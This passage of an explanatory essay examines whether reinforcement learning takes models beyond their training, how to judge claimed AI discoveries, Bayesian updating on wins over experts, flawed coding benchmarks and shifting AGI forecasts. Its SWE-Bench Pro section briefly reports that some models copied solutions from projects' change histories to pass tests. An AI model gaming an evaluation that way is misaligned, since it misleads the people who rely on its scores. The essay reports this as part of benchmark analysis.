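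Yuan and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning on problems that required combining functions, a model could handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had trained on. The ability carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on the individual functions didn't teach the model to combine them either, so the training task matters as well as the method. Yuan and colleagues think the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well when given many attempts.

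In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose a task that the base model could not do. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the puzzles and wrote new ones, so the model could not have read the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts at each.

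Pass-or-fail reward didn't help at first because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, but progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to pass-or-fail reward from that point, the model's success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model can practically reach. The model still needed help that people designed, including the partial credit, the timing of the switch and 742 training puzzles of the same kind. In separate tests with simulated bouncing balls, models trained with reinforcement learning did fairly well on harder or recombined problems and worst on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

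*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar weakness in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made models good at separate skills, often with more than 69 percent accuracy, but the models mostly failed problems that required two of these skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

### Why the experiments disagree

The dispute about combining skills seems to stem largely from differences in how the researchers prepared the models. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five problems only if they had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each problem separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

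*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that reinforcement learning needed the same kind of preparation on chains of four string functions. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 percent accuracy. Training first on examples of combined functions brought accuracy to about 40 percent in one version of the task and 48 percent in another, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 and 61 percent.

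Models don't always need worked solutions to combined problems before they train on reward. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small Llama model scored 37 percent on unfamiliar combinations of skills after learning the skills separately and then training on reward, compared with 10 percent for a version that learned by imitating combined examples.

The choice of problems for reinforcement learning also affects performance. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models of four sizes on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent after training on single problems. The largest was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent.

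*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. Before reinforcement learning, one can measure how often a model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can carry out the steps and also produce complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes it succeed more reliably. If it knows the steps but almost never combines them correctly, it can learn the combination from reward only if some attempts succeed. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

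The arithmetic of GRPO supports this explanation. If a model's success rate is one in 10,000, a group of 16 attempts contains a right answer only 0.16 percent of the time. If preparation raises the success rate to one in 20, that figure becomes 56 percent. Qu's tests used artificial tasks and three small models, so it is unclear how well the framework predicts results for large chatbots.

A result from Cai and colleagues fits the framework. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then gave each model 20 worked solutions from a teacher before reinforcement learning, for problems near the edge of what the model could solve, and repeated this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. So a small amount of imitation made reinforcement learning much more effective, but some of the new ability may have come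 from the teacher.

None of this evidence shows what percentage of a commercial chatbot's performance comes from imitation. Measuring even the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing the chatbot against its base model, and companies rarely release the base models of their leading systems. A percentage might not mean much anyway, because the two training stages depend on each other and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. On a hard problem, a language model without imitation training would probably never produce a right answer, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. A model with only imitation training might produce a right answer too rarely to be useful.

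### Claims of discovery

Discoveries might be better evidence that AI has gone beyond what people knew. Judging a claimed discovery requires knowing whether the result was new, who checked it and what people contributed.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI had solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős within a fixed budget. This result is more informative than a list of successes because it includes the failures, and it comes from an outside organization instead of the company that made the model. The solutions still need a thorough literature search, since some earlier ones turned out not to be new. People also supplied the questions, and finding a question worth answering is a large part of research.

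In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model that produced the company's proposed Navier–Stokes solution. Many include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI says results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A successful Lean check is good evidence that a proof is valid, whoever wrote it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had already proved the result.

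The figure of 722 is weak evidence of the model's ability unless we know how many problems it attempted. A single important result could be stronger evidence than the total. TNW reports that the collection includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Outsiders can't test how much human guidance the model needs until it is released.

The enzyme case shows why it matters what people supplied. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because "helped" can mean anything from making a minor suggestion to supplying the central idea.

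If the group's account is right, people gave Claude important knowledge after its training ended. The definition of transcendence covers only the people whose work is in the training data, so it would leave out this contribution. A fair test would compare what the researchers knew before they used Claude with what they knew afterward. The enzyme system could be new to the scientific literature even if Claude did not find it independently.

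A confirmed discovery would show that the model, or the larger system around it, had combined existing knowledge, found the answer by searching or developed its own method. Outperforming its human sources wouldn't show this, because a model can do that through skill denoising or skill selection alone. The three routes to discovery differ a lot in difficulty, since joining two published facts can produce a new result without a new idea.

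AlphaGo Zero developed new Go strategies without any human games, and it could do nothing except play Go. So a discovery by an AI system wouldn't show that imitation was responsible or that the system had general intelligence.

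## How far a win over experts should change a forecast of AGI

A win over experts can be evidence of AGI and still be very weak evidence. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is AGI divided by its probability if the system isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds of AGI by this ratio:

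$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Here *H* is the hypothesis that the system is AGI and *E* is the result. If the result is equally probable whether or not the system is AGI, the ratio is 1 and the estimate shouldn't change, however impressive the result looks.

### A narrow win and a broad one

To take an invented example, suppose someone initially gives a system a 10 percent chance of being AGI, or odds of 1 to 9.

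| Test | Chance of success if AGI | Chance of success if not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating experts at one narrow task | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 12% | 3% |
| Succeeding in many unfamiliar fields | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 50% | 1% |

The narrow win should barely change the person's estimate of the chance that the system is AGI, because a system with no general ability would probably have won too. The chess model, for example, won by averaging out blunders. Success in many unfamiliar fields would be rare without general ability, so it should raise that estimate to about 50%.

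Failing the narrow test is stronger evidence than passing it. A general system would nearly always pass, so a failure cuts the estimate from 10 percent to 3 percent.

Five independent narrow wins with the same probabilities would raise the estimate to 21 percent, but such wins are seldom independent. If the developer trained the system on material resembling all five tests, that training could explain every win, and the last four would barely change the estimate.

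The number in the table that people are most likely to dispute is the 0.10 probability that a system without general ability would succeed. Someone who puts it at 0.30 ends up at 25 percent instead of 50. Chen and colleagues assume it is low when they argue from range, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues' warning about training on test-like material is a reason to think it is higher. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require a set of systems that everyone already agreed were or weren't general.

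### This system, or AGI soon

A win over experts can be weak evidence about whether the winning system is AGI and still be relevant to when AGI will arrive. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, wasn't AGI. But anyone who had expected Kasparov to stay ahead of machines for another 20 years had a reason to think AI was progressing faster than they had assumed.

For a forecast of AGI by 2035, say, the likelihood ratio compares two possible futures. It divides the probability of seeing this result by now if AGI will arrive by 2035 by the probability of seeing it if AGI won't. A result that everyone expected in both futures shouldn't change the forecast. The most that a result can do is

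$$P(H\mid E)\le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

so a result that was almost certain can hardly raise the forecast at all. In June 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, gave a 98 percent chance that an AI system would beat a team of professional human forecasters in a tournament before 2030. Someone who agrees with them, and who puts the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50 percent, could raise that to at most 51 percent on learning that the win had happened. The win would tell them more if it came surprisingly early.

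The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is a better reason to revise a forecast, because it surprised even the test's designers.

### Wins on tests with doubtful answers

These calculations assume that the system really outperformed people, which can be hard to establish. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning. The 26 tests, in five languages, included labeling the emotion in a sentence, grouping texts by topic, ranking search results and rating how similar two sentences are. People averaged 77.6 points, which put them fourth, and the best model averaged 80.1.

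On 14 of the 26 tests, the best model scored outside the 95 percent confidence interval for the human score, a range meant to allow for chance. It scored above the interval on 12 tests and below it on two, both in Arabic.

El Assadi and colleagues doubt that all of the models' wins show superior understanding, because the people often disagreed with one another. On the emotion test, two people chose the same label for only 52 percent of the sentences. People scored 45.8, and the best model scored 75.4. In one sentence, the writer feels "very cheated" because someone else plays video games for hours a day while the writer supports the family. The answer key labels this sentence as joy. A model that has learned the labelers' habits may match the key, while a person who understands the sentence is marked wrong.

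The best model also beat people by a wide margin at grouping research papers by field, scoring 84.6 to their 49.2. The two people's groupings agreed no more than they would by chance. Many of the papers belonged to several fields, so there was no single correct grouping.

On tests like these, the likelihood ratio might even be below 1, because a narrow system that has learned the quirks of an answer key can beat a general system that has never seen the key.

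El Assadi and colleagues also say that models do best, relative to people, where people agree least. Their results only partly support this, because the best models also beat people on all four English tests of ranking search results, where the two people's rankings agreed fairly well (correlations between 0.64 and 0.85). Those wins look more genuine, but the human score is an average of two people, while the model score is the best of 13. The confidence interval for these tests is also just the range between the two people's scores, so a model can easily score outside it.

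Only three people took part in the study, all of them co-authors with experience in language processing but no special training for the tasks. Each test had between 20 and 50 items. El Assadi and colleagues expect that experts would have done better, particularly on technical material.

The study also shows that a win can be weak evidence of generality. Nine general-purpose language models, including GPT-5, took the ranking tests too. The best scored 78.0, compared with 88.3 for people and 94.8 for the best embedding model. The embedding model scored highest even though it can't hold a conversation or write a program, as the language models can.

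### Wins on tests with known answers

Coding benchmarks have different flaws. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

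They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Others had tests that checked for features the description left out. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score only around 84 percent, while the best model at the time scored 80.9 percent.

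Flawed tests of this kind make models look worse than they are, but prior exposure to the answers makes them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a setting that the tests required but the description didn't specify. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. This establishes that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

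A high score on this benchmark also can't show that a model has outperformed its sources, because the tests come from fixes that human programmers had already made.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same type. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

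If no model could pass a broken task, the engineers' count would limit scores to 65.9 percent. The best model scored 14.4 points higher, so it must have passed many of the tasks they considered broken. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions, but the engineers gave this as the most common problem in only 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Models may have guessed some unstated requirements or already known the original fix.

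A model can also get a high score by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI has a stake in how people judge these benchmarks, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable cases at 15 to 24 percent. OpenAI's figure is higher, but the two are fairly compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

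Even broad success can be much weaker evidence of general ability if the system may have seen the tests in training. In the earlier illustration, success in many unfamiliar fields raised the estimate to 50 percent. If there is an even chance that the system saw the tests, and seeing them would let a system without general ability succeed 90 percent of the time, such a system's overall chance of success rises from 10 to 50 percent. The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to 1.8, and the estimate rises only to 17 percent.

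### Which people the model beat

Even when a test is sound, it matters which people the AI is compared with. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses a Metaculus chart comparing AI systems and people at predicting events. As of May 2026, the chart seemed to show AI approaching the site's community prediction, which combines all its users' forecasts, but still far behind its professional forecasters.

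Like the vote among chess players, the community prediction averages out individual errors. A model that matched that prediction would probably outperform most of the forecasters who contributed to it, but not the best ones.

A similar issue came up with the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, which benchmarks language models against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One reader called the comparison unfair because it set a single model's forecast against the median forecast of a group. Comparing one model with one superforecaster would be fairer for judging which is the better individual forecaster. The group is the right comparison for an organization considering whether to replace its panel of superforecasters with a model.

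The definition of AGI should determine which people a system is compared with. If the definition requires beating the best accountants, a system far from meeting it could still beat the average accountant, so that win is weak evidence of AGI, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of AGI also depend on what forecasters have to predict. Metaculus has two main AGI questions. One is about "weakly general AI", and Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* contains an early version of its criteria. The other, about the first "general AI system", is more demanding. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists most of its criteria as they stood in March 2026, and *In what year will we have AGI*, an online forecasting question, summarizes all four.

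The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition based on paid work:

| | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Metaculus, "general AI system" | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily do | Tasks that at least some people can do | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
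| Conversation | A Turing test like that of the Loebner chatbot competition | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine | No separate test |
| Knowledge and skill | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects; 90% of programming problems right on the first try | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation |
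| Other requirements | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions | Running costs no more than five times those of human labor |

Both Metaculus questions require a single unified system, so a company couldn't satisfy either one by combining a chess program, a chatbot and a robot built for separate purposes.

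Metaculus's criteria, like Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, give a model no extra credit for beating experts. A model can't satisfy the "general AI system" question until it can build the car, however good it is at mathematics. Someone also has to demonstrate the required abilities, or the developers have to state credibly that their system has them, and a company that sells coding assistants may not prioritize mastering an old video game.

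The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires beating skilled professionals, but one win covers only some of the tasks in one occupation. A footnote to its article describes AGI differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best professional may be far better than one at the 90th percentile, so respondents with different standards in mind could give different dates even if they agree on how AI will develop.

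The Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047. The experts' two figures together imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

### Later dates while scores rose

Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved later for about a year while benchmark scores kept rising. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively give a 50 percent chance that it will have arrived.

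| Date of reading | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The starting point comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the October 2025 figures come from Metaculus' list of questions. The median date for "weakly general AI" moved later by 16 months between August 2025 and July 2026, while the median for the more demanding question moved earlier by eight months between October 2025 and July 2026.

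The passage of time alone could account for the later dates. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that a qualifying system would appear before January 9, 2026, but none did. A forecaster who learned nothing else would rule out the dates before then and raise the chances of the remaining ones in proportion. The new median would be the old 62.5th percentile, which lay somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030. August 2028 is within that range, so the median could have moved later even if forecasters took the rising scores as evidence that AGI was getting closer.

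Forecasters may also have already expected the higher scores, and so had no reason to revise their dates. Or they may have concluded that benchmark scores are little help in predicting results on the particular tests in the criteria. A change in who was forecasting could also have affected the medians, since 1,674 people had answered the question by August 2025 and about 1,800 by October 2026. We can't tell from the medians which of these explanations is right, and several could be true at once.

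Between July and October 2026, the median forecast date on Metaculus moved almost a year earlier for "weakly general AI" and about two years earlier for a "general AI system". OpenAI released Astra and announced its Navier–Stokes result during those months. Forecasters may have been reacting to one or both, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

In the October reading, forecasters also gave a 25 percent chance that "weakly general AI" would arrive by September 23, 2026, a date already past. Some may not have updated their forecasts. Others may think an existing system will turn out to meet the criteria, since the early version of the rules uses the date when a system and its abilities become public, even if judges accept it later.

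### Experts who underestimated benchmark scores

Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and it had earlier found the same pattern on three other benchmarks.

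GPT-5.2's 33 percent is less dramatic than it sounds, because it is five of 15 problems, and solving one more or one fewer would have changed the score by almost seven points. According to a note under the article, earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

In another example, the spring 2026 survey asked about measurements by METR, an organization that tests how long a software task AI models can complete, based on the time it takes a human expert. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

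These errors could mean that the experts' date of 2050 for AGI is also too late. If people consistently underestimate how fast AI improves, they may do the same in long-range forecasts. But the experts could have underestimated the benchmark scores and still be right that a high score is far from outperforming strong professionals in every occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have, on average, raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040. They rated that effect in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Over roughly the same period, Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later. Both changes can be reasonable, because a technology can transform many industries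 before any single system can pass a Turing test, do well on the SAT and finish *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A benchmark forecast can prove wrong within weeks, but a forecast of AGI in 2050 may take decades to check. So no one can tell yet whether people who underestimate benchmark scores also expect AGI later than it will arrive.
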